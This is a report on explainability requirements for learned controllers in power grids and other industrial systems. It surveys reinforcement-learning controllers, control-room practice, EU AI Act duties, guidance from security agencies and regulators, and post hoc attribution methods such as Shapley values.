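# Explainability requirements for learned controllers in power grids and other safety-critical industrial systems

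## Learned controllers in grid operation and who needs explanations of them

A learned controller is software that chooses control actions using a rule it learned from data or in simulation. In most cases nobody can read the rule, because it is encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network. Explainability requirements are conditions that the people responsible for a power grid or an industrial plant place on such software, specifying which reasons for its decisions they must be able to obtain, in what form and how soon. Sensible requirements depend on what the controller does and how fast it has to act, both of which follow from how people run the grid.

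### How a control room runs a grid

A grid stores almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. In Europe, the grid's frequency stays at 50 hertz when the two match and falls when consumption exceeds generation. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article from the Swiss grid company Swissgrid, lists common causes of a mismatch: poor forecasts of weather or consumption, sudden changes at power plants, and unusual international flows. The system operator, the company that runs the high-voltage grid, then calls on power plants and other providers to adjust at short notice. The industry calls this balancing energy or control energy.

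A grid can balance supply and demand and still exceed its operating limits. Current heats power lines, so each line has a thermal limit. Engineers divide the flow by that limit to get the line loading, and a value above 1 is an overload. Voltage must stay within a set range at every substation. The grid must also satisfy N-1 security, meaning it stays within its limits after the loss of any single element. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 review by Britain's National Energy System Operator, adds checks on short-circuit currents and on whether voltage or frequency would become unstable in the seconds after a failure.

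Control-room operators monitor the grid through two layers of software. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements from the equipment and sends commands back. The energy management system uses these measurements to estimate the grid's current state and calculate what would happen if a given line or transformer failed. At TenneT, the Dutch system operator, control-room teams run such security studies and congestion analyses around the clock, according to DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026).

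When a line overloads, operators can pay one power plant to produce less and another to produce more, or they can curtail wind and solar output. Both cost money, and balancing the British transmission system cost £2,506 million in 2023/24. Operators can relieve the line more cheaply through topology control, which changes how lines, generators and loads connect at substations. NESO describes this as a longstanding manual practice in which operators carry out one, or rarely two, switching actions identified in advance.

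Take a line with a thermal limit of 500 megawatts that carries 550. Its loading is 1.10. It leaves a substation with two busbars, the heavy conductors to which everything at the substation connects, and a second line feeds power into the same busbar. A learned controller recommends moving that second line to the other busbar. Electricity spreads over every available path and favours those with lower impedance, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance. After the move, power from the second line has to go a longer way round to reach the overloaded one, so less of it does. A power-flow calculation might now put the loading at 0.93. (The numbers are invented, but the manoeuvre is ordinary.)

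An operator can check the 0.93 figure but will find it harder to tell why the software proposed this switching action out of hundreds, whether the grid would still keep running if it lost a neighbouring line, and whether somebody will have to reverse the action in an hour when the wind picks up.

### How reinforcement learning trains a controller

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, set the method out for the heating network of a research factory. At each step the software receives the state *s*, a list of measurements and other inputs, and picks an action *a*. The plant moves to a new state *s′* with probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and a reward function returns a number. The policy, written π(*a* | *s*),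 is the rule that turns states into actions; it gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

as large as possible. Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In the factory, the state includes storage temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and the running times of two combined heat and power units. Every 180 seconds, the policy picks one of three settings for each of four components, which gives 81 possible combinations. The reward is a weighted sum of energy costs, maintenance costs, and penalties for temperature deviations and frequent switching, and people express their priorities by choosing the weights. An engineer can't point to a line of code in the trained policy as the reason a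 boiler came on at a particular time.

The policy also depends on the simulator used to train it. The factory model matched measured energy totals to within about 6% over two days, but the controller performed markedly worse on the real network than in simulation. It did run stably, and an ordinary rule-based controller was set to take over whenever the temperature in the buffer storage left its permitted range.

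Most of the research on learned controllers for power grids goes back to Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests held every year from 2019 to 2023. Entrants had to keep a simulated grid running for as long as possible in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French system operator. *RL2Grid* (2025), a later benchmark built on the same simulator, models thermal limits on lines, waiting times before a line can reconnect, limits on how quickly generators can change output, and the equations of alternating-current power flow. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) still uses the contests' test bed, under the name AI4RealNet L2RPN Benchmark.

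Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, retraced much of that history on the grid of the first contest, which has 14 substations and 20 lines. Even this small network allows 405 switching actions, or 203 once duplicates are gone. They measured how much of a fixed period of 8,064 steps each controller survived on average:

| Controller | Share of the period survived |
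|---|---|
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, adjusting generators | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, switching at substations | 40.3% |
| The same family of method, with tuned rewards and hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search with a simple survival reward | 98.4% |

The last row borrows from the game-playing program AlphaZero. In the baseline set-up, the controller waits until a line's loading reaches 0.98, then simulates up to 250 possible continuations before it acts. A version that searched without any learned policy or value estimate still survived about 90% of the period. An engineer can replay a search to explain an action, which isn't possible with a policy stored in network weights. Zetto and colleagues note that hand-written expert systems with no reinforcement learning also took several top-three places in the contests. The survival figures alone don't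 establish how much a grid gains from an opaque policy over search and good rules, particularly in a real transmission network with thousands of nodes.

### How much time there is to explain

Grid control operates on several timescales. Protection is the fastest. When a tree touches a line, for example, a relay detects the fault current and a circuit breaker opens within tens of milliseconds or slightly longer. Emergency control acts within seconds, for instance by automatically disconnecting some consumers when frequency collapses. Congestion management, which includes the busbar move, has minutes to hours, because an overloaded conductor takes minutes to heat up and forecasts reveal many overloads the day before.

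A person cannot read an explanation in a tenth of a second or make use of one in five seconds, so explanations of protection and emergency controllers can help only before deployment or after an event. During operation, the grid depends on the limits engineers have built in. Only in slower control tasks does a person have time to consider an explanation before deciding.

The speed of the software is separate from the time the grid allows for a decision. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) treats decision time, in milliseconds per step, as the most relevant measure of whether a topology controller could work in practice. If a line at 1.10 leaves ten minutes to act, a controller that responds in 50 milliseconds leaves nearly all of that time to the operator. Conventional topology software can take 2 to 15 minutes on very large networks with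 many constraints, according to NESO. A fast policy could therefore give operators time for an explanation, if the company uses the saved time that way.

When a company automates a slow decision, the explanation may come only after the action, even though there was time to give it beforehand. Switzerland has done this with balancing energy.

### What runs today

Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* activates balancing energy without waiting for a person. It started as a decision-support tool in 2024 and began operating automatically in May 2025. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a slide deck for market participants, reports that it handles 96% of balancing activations. The company also reports that the average error in forecasting the imbalance fell from 81 to 51 megawatts, and that projected annual costs fell from €256 million to €198 million. Operators still watch the grid as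 a whole and regularly check the results.

Only part of the autopilot is learned, however. A trained model forecasts the imbalance, and an economic optimisation then chooses among the available balancing products. An engineer can state the optimisation's goal exactly, but nobody can tell from inspecting the model why it produced a given forecast.

Elsewhere machine learning mostly informs people. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lists two current uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts the behaviour of batteries and large flexible loads and the other detects unusual market prices, and neither issues control actions. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that US utilities likewise use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work. Some local systems do more than inform people. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues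 (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, cite software at Entergy Louisiana that reads smart-meter data, predicts transformer failures and helps reroute power. The software has reportedly prevented 536 outages. They add that the industry still approaches fully autonomous grid optimisation cautiously, and they describe deep reinforcement learning for grid control as something researchers have studied.

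NESO found that 13 system operators have topology software in live use, though its review describes the tools as confined to test environments or limited control-room support. Most of the tools are conventional optimisers. A handful of operators are starting to add machine learning, and TenneT's GridOptions tool, which proposes switching moves to operators, is among the better-known efforts.

Several control-room assistants are at the trial stage:

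- The European project AI4REALNET released its assistant AINETUS as open source in 2026. It includes reinforcement-learning agents that advise operators, and part of the project is about moving it from simulation to real operation, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*.
- California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that sorts through outage reports, which Stewart and colleagues describe.
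- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will test operator-support tools with Amazon in its own operations centre, as AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports.
- Britain's operator has a research partnership with an Alphabet team on dispatch, the minute-by-minute instruction of power plants, which NESO's *The Volta programme* outlines.

In the sources reviewed here, policies that switch a transmission grid on their own have run only in simulation. A utility in Überlingen and its research partners built AI controllers for local German grids, but they also tested these prototypes only in simulation, using data from one industrial estate. A more basic obstacle, according to NS Energy, is that many local grid companies do not measure what is happening on their own lines.

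So the demand for explanations comes before deployment. This is reasonable, since a company has to decide what it will accept before it connects a controller, but it means that much of the evidence comes from prototypes.

### Four words that people mix up

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a controller made a particular decision, often through a separate method that runs alongside the controller. For the busbar move, such a method might show that the 1.10 loading and high wind output influenced the recommendation most.

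Interpretability is a property of the controller itself. A controller is interpretable if its rule is simple enough for people to read directly, for example a short list of if-then conditions on line loadings.

Transparency concerns the whole system: who built it, what data and simulator they used, how they tested it, and what records it keeps in operation.

Formal assurance is a mathematical guarantee that a controller will stay within specified limits under certain assumptions, such as "no switching action will push any line's loading above 1.0, provided the grid model is correct". The guarantee can hold even if nobody understands the controller, and it does not explain why the controller chose a particular action.

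Definitions of transparency and interpretability vary. ERCOT uses "transparency" to mean exposing how a model makes decisions, and "interpretability" to mean that the user understands how inputs contribute to a prediction. This report would call both explainability. A contract or rule that asks for a "transparent" controller can therefore mean several quite different things.

### Who needs an explanation, and what would be enough

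The **operator** has to accept the busbar move, reject it or choose another action within minutes, usually while handling other problems. For that decision, the operator needs only the predicted loading on the affected lines, the result of the N-1 check, one or two alternatives with their consequences, and a warning if the current situation is outside what the controller was trained on. An explanation of the neural network's weights would take up time without helping the operator decide.

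Trust depends on more than explanations, and perhaps mainly on other things. When the first version of the Swiss tool reached the control room, the staff asked why a machine should suddenly do better than people with decades of practice. They hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Steiner credits the turnaround to open discussions, technical adjustments, a team of interns who helped run the tool, management attention and a joint decision to try it. That account, which is a company's description of its own success, does not mention explanations of single recommendations. Similarly, in NESO's interviews, operators did not mind AI tools that helped them with their tasks.

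Unfamiliar patterns of behaviour are a harder problem than any single odd recommendation. Lademann and colleagues warn that even a good controller may run a plant so differently from what its operators are used to that they resist it. The Swiss autopilot, for example, makes somewhat more counter-activations (calls for balancing energy that offset one another) because it takes a riskier path that is cheaper overall. A person who saw only one of those reversals would probably think it was a mistake. Operators at neighbouring companies may need explanations too. In simulations that RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes, overall grid performance began to decline as more operators gained AI, because those without it struggled to understand their neighbours' actions.

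The **engineer** decides, before commissioning, whether to connect the controller and within what bounds. An explanation of a single busbar move helps little with this decision, because the engineer has to know how the policy behaves across the range of states the grid can reach, including rare ones, and whether it relies on a quirk of the simulator. It would be enough to have a map of where the controller fails or becomes erratic, an account of which inputs drive it, a fallback shown to work in tests on the real system, and a list of changes that would make the tests out of date. This list is easy to neglect, but a change in market rules can make tests out of date. Switzerland planned a new price rule for imbalances from January 2026, and Swissgrid warned beforehand that its forecasting model, trained on two years of history, could not predict how market participants would react. Once the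 rule took effect, any earlier explanation of the model would have been out of date because it described the old market.

After a blackout or a near miss, the **investigator** must establish what caused it and what has to change. Suppose the busbar move went ahead and a second line tripped four minutes later. To replay the decision, the investigator needs complete records of the measurements the controller received, the exact version of the policy, the action it proposed, the checks that ran and what the operator did. The investigator can then also change one input at a time to see whether the recommendation changes. Any explanation written afterwards without these records is a guess. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Much of this problem comes from poor record-keeping, which a company can fix without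 any advance in explaining neural networks. RAND raises a concern that is harder to address, that there may be no way to understand a harmful decision even when the facts are available.

The **regulator** decides whether to allow a use and later audits whether the company has kept to the terms. Regulators need evidence that somebody outside the company can check: a stated scope, test results that include the failures, named people who answer for the system, and logs to sample. They rarely need the reason for a single switching action. Guarantees and fallback matter more when a wrong action could do more damage. Stewart and colleagues distinguish uses by their consequences, so autonomous protection may call for manual fallback, while more automation is acceptable for customer energy reports. Grid companies are asking for some of this themselves. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European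 transmission system operators, called for auditability standards and clear liability rules for control-room AI, whatever the law already requires. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' AI use has already cited risk in a "growing dependency".

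## What laws, regulators and security agencies ask for

None of the laws and guidance documents below yet requires a grid company to explain a learned controller's decisions. The EU AI Act comes closest, because from December 2027 it will require logging, interpretable output and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. However, the European Commission's draft interpretation excludes most of its own examples of grid software from that class. Security agencies and Britain's energy regulator have published advice that covers far more systems but is not binding. An order from New York's regulator is binding, but it only requires utilities to report which AI they use and how they manage it. No provision described here includes a measurable test of whether a controller is explainable enough.

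### When grid software is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state. Many of its duties concern high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. Point 2 of the annex covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned controller on a power grid is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is a safety component.

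Recital 55, in the explanatory text at the front of the Act, describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health, safety and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. In May 2026 the Commission issued draft guidelines on how to apply the category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions that must all hold: the system must be intended for use as a safety component, that use must concern the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the company using the system must be a "critical entity", a status that national authorities assign under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services.

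Because of the last condition, the same controller could be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. A company need not tell its software supplier whether it has the designation. It can instead use its procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

The Commission reads "safety component" narrowly. It recognises six safety functions:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm
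- detecting maintenance needs that would directly compromise the infrastructure if nobody dealt with them
- preventing harm by directly protecting the infrastructure
- controlling or limiting possible harm
- reducing the consequences of harm
- supervising another system that performs a safety function.

Software that only informs people, organises work or optimises cost and performance falls outside. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its online help desk for the Act, gives these examples for electricity, among others:

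| AI system | High-risk? | Ground for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control guarding a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection in grid data, supporting decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
| Anomaly detection in grid data, for an operator to check | No | Only adds to what the operator can consider |
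| Warnings of coming outages, sent to the control centre | No | One precaution among several, and takes no action itself |
| Demand forecasts for optimising the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance, supervised by a person | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Assistant that predicts consumption and makes recommendations | No | No direct safety function |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart because both look for unusual patterns in operating data and leave the decision to a person. The difference seems to be their stated purpose, so a supplier could perhaps move a product from one category to the other by describing it differently.

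The Commission's reasons also conflict. It excludes the outage-warning system partly because the grid can operate safely without it. Yet its road-traffic examples of safety components include software that detects overweight objects on vulnerable bridges. The Commission compares this software to an emergency button and says people can manage the bridge without it. Recital 55 supports the reasoning about the bridge. On that reading, safety components are normally dispensable, so being dispensable can't be a reason to exclude one.

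None of the electricity examples is a controller that acts on the grid by itself, so it is unclear whether software for the busbar move from the previous section would be included. If the software only proposes the move, it is probably excluded, because an operator decides and acts, as with the outage warning. If the software carries out the switching, the closest example is a road system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, which the Commission includes. The Commission excludes a system that analyses traffic without triggering any change.

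Even then, a grid company could argue that its switching controller is not a safety component. Protection relays work independently and would disconnect a faulted line whatever the controller did, and companies value topology control largely because it saves money. But reducing a line's loading from 1.10 does protect the conductor from overheating. If a company could no longer run the grid without the controller, the controller would fit Recital 55's description less well, even though its failure would do more damage.

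Automatic balancing is a similarly unclear case. Switzerland is outside the EU, but a company in the EU could build a system like Swissgrid's autopilot. The imbalance forecast alone matches one of the excluded examples, even though the Commission accepts that a bad forecast can affect grid stability. But that example assumes that a person supervises the forecast and uses it for planning, so it offers little guidance on software that activates balancing energy based on that forecast.

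If the draft does not change, the duty to make output interpretable will mostly not apply to advisory tools, where an operator could use an explanation before acting. It is more likely to apply to systems that act directly, some of them too fast for an operator to read an explanation first.

Article 6(3) of the Act also exempts listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. McCann FitzGerald expect this exemption to matter little here, since a system that directly protects infrastructure by definition does more than that.

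The draft guidelines could still change. The consultation ran until 23 June 2026, and Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that the final version should arrive before the high-risk duties apply. Even the final version will not be binding, though Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use it as a benchmark. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

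### Logging, interpretation and human oversight

For Annex III systems, EU lawmakers postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and, according to McCann FitzGerald, left their substance unchanged. A high-risk system already in use by that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies retrain learned controllers as the grid and the market change. If routine retraining does not count as a significant design change, a controller commissioned in 2027 could stay exempt for many years.

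Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A grid company that builds a controller for its own use is therefore a provider. A company that buys a controller is a deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people.

**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system could present a risk, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in operation. Other articles require the provider and deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. Providers of grid software must therefore decide which events to record, so one might log every measurement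 the policy received and another only the commands the policy issued. An investigator could replay the busbar decision from the fuller log but not from the commands alone.

Under Article 13, a system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

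"Interpret" can mean at least two things here. One supplier might explain what a recommendation means by showing the operator that 0.93 is the predicted loading after the busbar move, assuming a particular wind forecast, and that the grid would survive the loss of a neighbouring line. Another might partly explain why the software made the recommendation by using feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, to show that the 1.10 loading and the wind mattered most to the policy. Both suppliers could claim to comply, and the article doesn't specify which kind of information is enough. For accuracy, Article 15 requires providers to declare the levels they achieved and the metrics they used, but the Act has no equivalent requirement for interpretability.

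**Article 14** requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. For congestion management, this could mean that an operator approves each action. For a controller that sheds load within seconds, a stop button helps only with the next decision, so oversight would have to rely mainly on limits set beforehand and checks afterwards.

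Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers the high-risk systems in Annex III, except the infrastructure systems in point 2. A household that loses power because a learned controller disconnected its street therefore cannot use Article 86 to ask why. For grids, the remaining duty is for the provider to inform the company using the system.

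The European Commission plans further guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements. The guidelines could make "sufficiently transparent" more precise. Until they appear, a grid company that wants a particular kind of explanation will have to specify it in the contract.

### Advice from security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is advice for owners and operators of any critical infrastructure, including water treatment and manufacturing as well as power. Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, from SCADA systems to the controllers on individual machines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the advice with the National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands,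 New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following it is voluntary, according to a disclaimer at the end.

The agencies link a lack of explainability to longer recovery after a failure, risks to physical safety, reduced system availability and more complicated troubleshooting. All four arise because engineers who can't follow a model's decisions struggle to diagnose its errors, correct them or audit the system. If a topology controller starts proposing moves that overload a neighbouring line, the cause might be a faulty sensor, an outdated grid model or something false that the policy learned. The company would probably have to run without the controller until its engineers found out which. This argument for explainability is more practical than the usual one about trust, and it concerns engineers and investigators more than the operator on shift.

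CISA and its partners use "explainability" for individual decisions and "transparency" for the whole system, as in the previous section. ERCOT uses "transparency" differently, so a Texas utility that follows both documents has to keep track of two meanings. The agencies don't keep to their own distinction. In the next paragraph of their document, they complain that opaque models make the rationale for decisions hard to understand, and they call this a lack of transparency.

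The agencies advise companies to explore interpretable models or explanation tools "where possible", and operators to ask for output with clear documentation of how the system reached it. But they call it an open question whether the available techniques would be adequate for OT. A company that buys an explanation tool therefore can't cite this guidance as evidence that the tool is good enough.

The guidance includes a fictional company's assessment of an AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and allows the system to use at most 80% of network bandwidth. It sets no target for explanations. The closest requirement is that false alarms should be rare and come with context.

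The agencies are more specific about record-keeping. They say companies should inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them, then log the inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, separate from people and ordinary machines. After an incident, an investigator could then see whether the AI or the person on shift sent a command to a breaker. In an example about predictive maintenance, the audit trail consists of all operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. The example doesn't mention recording which version of the learned policy was running, which an investigator would also need.

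CISA and its partners also advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They cite safety and also latency, because an AI system may not meet the strict timing that some industrial processes require. A tool that only makes recommendations can go through a company's existing process for approving changes. Software that directly influences control needs more care, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI is changing the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in. They say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments.

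This advice works for congestion management, where an operator can approve a busbar move, but not for protection, where nobody has time to approve anything. Applied literally, it would keep learned controllers out of such fast tasks, or at least confine them to limits that engineers set beforehand.

Several other recommendations would work even if nobody could explain the controller:

- Companies should decide in advance at what level of poor performance they will switch back to conventional automation or manual control.
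- Engineers should test a system on dedicated equipment, then in more realistic conditions that include real hardware, before testing it in production.
- Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, temperature sensors or what they can see and hear.
- Suppliers should disclose where their products contain AI, warn customers about signs that it gives improper advice, and let operators turn AI features off.

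The agencies acknowledge that AI may not meet the rigorous safety standards for industrial systems, and that most international AI standards suit office computing better than plant equipment.

### What energy regulators are doing

Ofgem regulates Great Britain's energy markets and networks. The second edition of its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) sets out good practice for energy companies and their suppliers. It adds no binding rules, but companies must still meet their licence conditions when they use AI.

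Ofgem assumes that AI systems can be neither fully tested nor completely explained, and gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. This is too broad, because a short list of rules learned from data counts as AI under most definitions, and anyone can read it. But the assumption does fit the control policies that most grid research produces, and it helps explain why Ofgem asks for "proportionate" explainability rather than a complete account of each decision.

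Under a practice added in the May 2026 edition, companies should make specific people responsible for monitoring, validating and interpreting AI results, and should keep records of the basis of AI decisions. Where necessary, these records should be detailed enough for others to review the input and check the processing. Users should also have a way to escalate a decision that looks wrong, biased or opaque. In a control room, an operator could escalate a switching recommendation because nobody on shift could explain it, without having to show that it was wrong, but this would help only if the switching could wait.

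Ofgem wrote the practice mainly with people affected by AI in mind, and the foreword links the stronger expectations to customer service, pricing and automated decision-making. Its advice on engineering risk tends to favour controls around the AI. Ofgem expects the wider system, including people and conventional safety equipment, to provide much of the reliability, because the uncertainty of an AI component may be difficult or even impossible to determine. It suggests independent monitoring, for example by comparing the system with a digital twin, a simulated copy that runs alongside it.

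Ofgem doesn't say how much explanation is proportionate. It prefers to regulate outcomes, arguing that detailed rules would have to anticipate every eventuality in a fast-changing technology. This is reasonable for a regulator that oversees everything from billing chatbots to network control, but it means companies can't be sure beforehand that their records will be good enough.

Ofgem is firmer about responsibility. In July 2026 it brought companies and AI experts together to discuss AI in decisions about investment in critical infrastructure. According to *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, the trade association AMO's summary of the findings, people and organisations must remain accountable for decisions with operational or safety consequences, however much they automate.

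That principle doesn't settle who is liable when something goes wrong. In a November 2024 white paper, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids, raised but did not answer the question of liability when nobody could understand a recommendation. An operator could face that question after accepting a recommendation that caused an outage or after rejecting one that would have prevented it. The white paper is guidance, not a mandatory standard.

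NERC's section on explainability draws a comparison with a check that control rooms already make. The state estimator is the part of the energy management system that works out the grid's current state, and engineers judge its result by the residuals:

*r* = *z* − *h*(*x̂*)

Here *z* is a measurement, *x̂* is the estimated state of the grid, and *h*(*x̂*) is what the meter should read if the estimate is right. If the meter on a line shows 550 megawatts and the estimate implies 520, the residual is 30 megawatts, and an engineer will suspect the meter or the data about that line. People can therefore rely on the estimator without following every step of its calculation.

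A check like NERC's can catch a bad forecast, but it is much less useful for judging a learned controller's choices. After the busbar move, an operator can compare the predicted loading of 0.93 with the measured loading, and a large gap would show that the prediction was poor. No measurement, however, shows whether this was the best of several hundred possible moves or why the policy preferred it.

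State regulators in the US are still finding out what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI systems within 60 days. The utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will judge against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", according to Utility Dive. The commission lists transparency problems and brittleness among its concerns, but the order as reported does not require utilities to explain individual AI decisions.

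It defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This could usefully cover conventional optimisers as well as learned controllers, since a utility couldn't then exclude a system by disputing whether it learned its rule. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and that the commission will use the information to decide what regulation is needed. Officials described the monitoring as one of the first efforts of its kind in the country.

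Connecticut may follow. In October its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator for an inquiry, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They want details of each AI system, including its level of human oversight, the protocols that govern it and any outside suppliers. The petition does not bind the utilities. Tong's office knows that the utilities use AI in their operations, but the extent is not public.

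## The case for explaining an opaque controller after training

A company that has trained a neural network to recommend switching actions can leave the network unchanged and use a separate method to find out which measurements drove a given recommendation. Researchers call such methods post hoc because they are applied only after training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts explanations by what they explain: the policy as a whole, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. An operator deciding whether to accept the busbar move needs an explanation of a single action, which most of the methods below provide.

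### Reasons to keep the opaque controller

Neural policies may perform best. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for the battery of an office building with solar panels. Their best neural policy gained 568 euros over the existing controller on the test data, while a small decision tree that imitated the policy gained 29. If a gap like that carried over to a grid, a company that insisted on a readable controller would give up most of the gain. But the data cover one building over three summer months, and two of the other neural policies did worse than the existing controller. Search also did well without a learned policy in Zetto and colleagues' tests. A company would have to measure the advantage on its own grid before relying on this argument.

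Post-hoc methods also need no retraining. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that an explanation method should treat the model as a black box, so that it works on any model, including future ones. Engineers at a grid company can add explanations to a controller they have already tested, and the test results stay valid because the controller hasn't changed. They can also apply the same method to controllers from two suppliers and compare the results, without either supplier revealing its network's weights.

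A third argument is that operators and auditors need explanations of single decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. Test results mostly help with the second. An operator can't learn from them whether to accept a particular busbar move, and an auditor can't learn why the company carried it out. Tirupati and Fu (2025), two ERCOT staff, say in *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* that grid and market software has to be interpretable and traceable, and they list legal disputes and regulatory compliance among the reasons. If a power plant owner loses money because of a dispatch instruction and disputes it, the company can't answer by citing the controller's average performance.

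Explanations can also reveal that a model gets good results for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right 94% of the time on held-out posts, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. A topology controller could exploit a similar quirk of its simulator. If simulated maintenance outages always began at 8 a.m., the controller might learn to react to the time of day. It would still score well in that simulator, but an engineer who saw the time of day at the top of the explanations would have reason to investigate.

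### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the two dominant methods of feature attribution. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the earnings are the change in the model's output once all the inputs are known.

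Suppose a policy has two inputs, the loading of the overloaded line and the current topology, and its output is a score for the busbar move. The score is 0.1 with neither input known, 0.5 with only the line loading, 0.3 with only the topology, and 0.9 with both. The two inputs together raise the score by 0.8. How much each one adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

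| Order | Added by line loading | Added by topology |
|---|---|---|
| Line loading first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Topology first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For a set *N* of *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the set. With two inputs, this proportion is always 1/2, which gives the averages in the table.

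The shares add up to the change in the score, here 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. They are also consistent, meaning that if a policy changes so that an input adds more, whichever other inputs are known, that input's share can't fall. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have both properties and give nothing to a missing input. This suits auditing, because two auditors who agree on *v* must arrive at the same shares.

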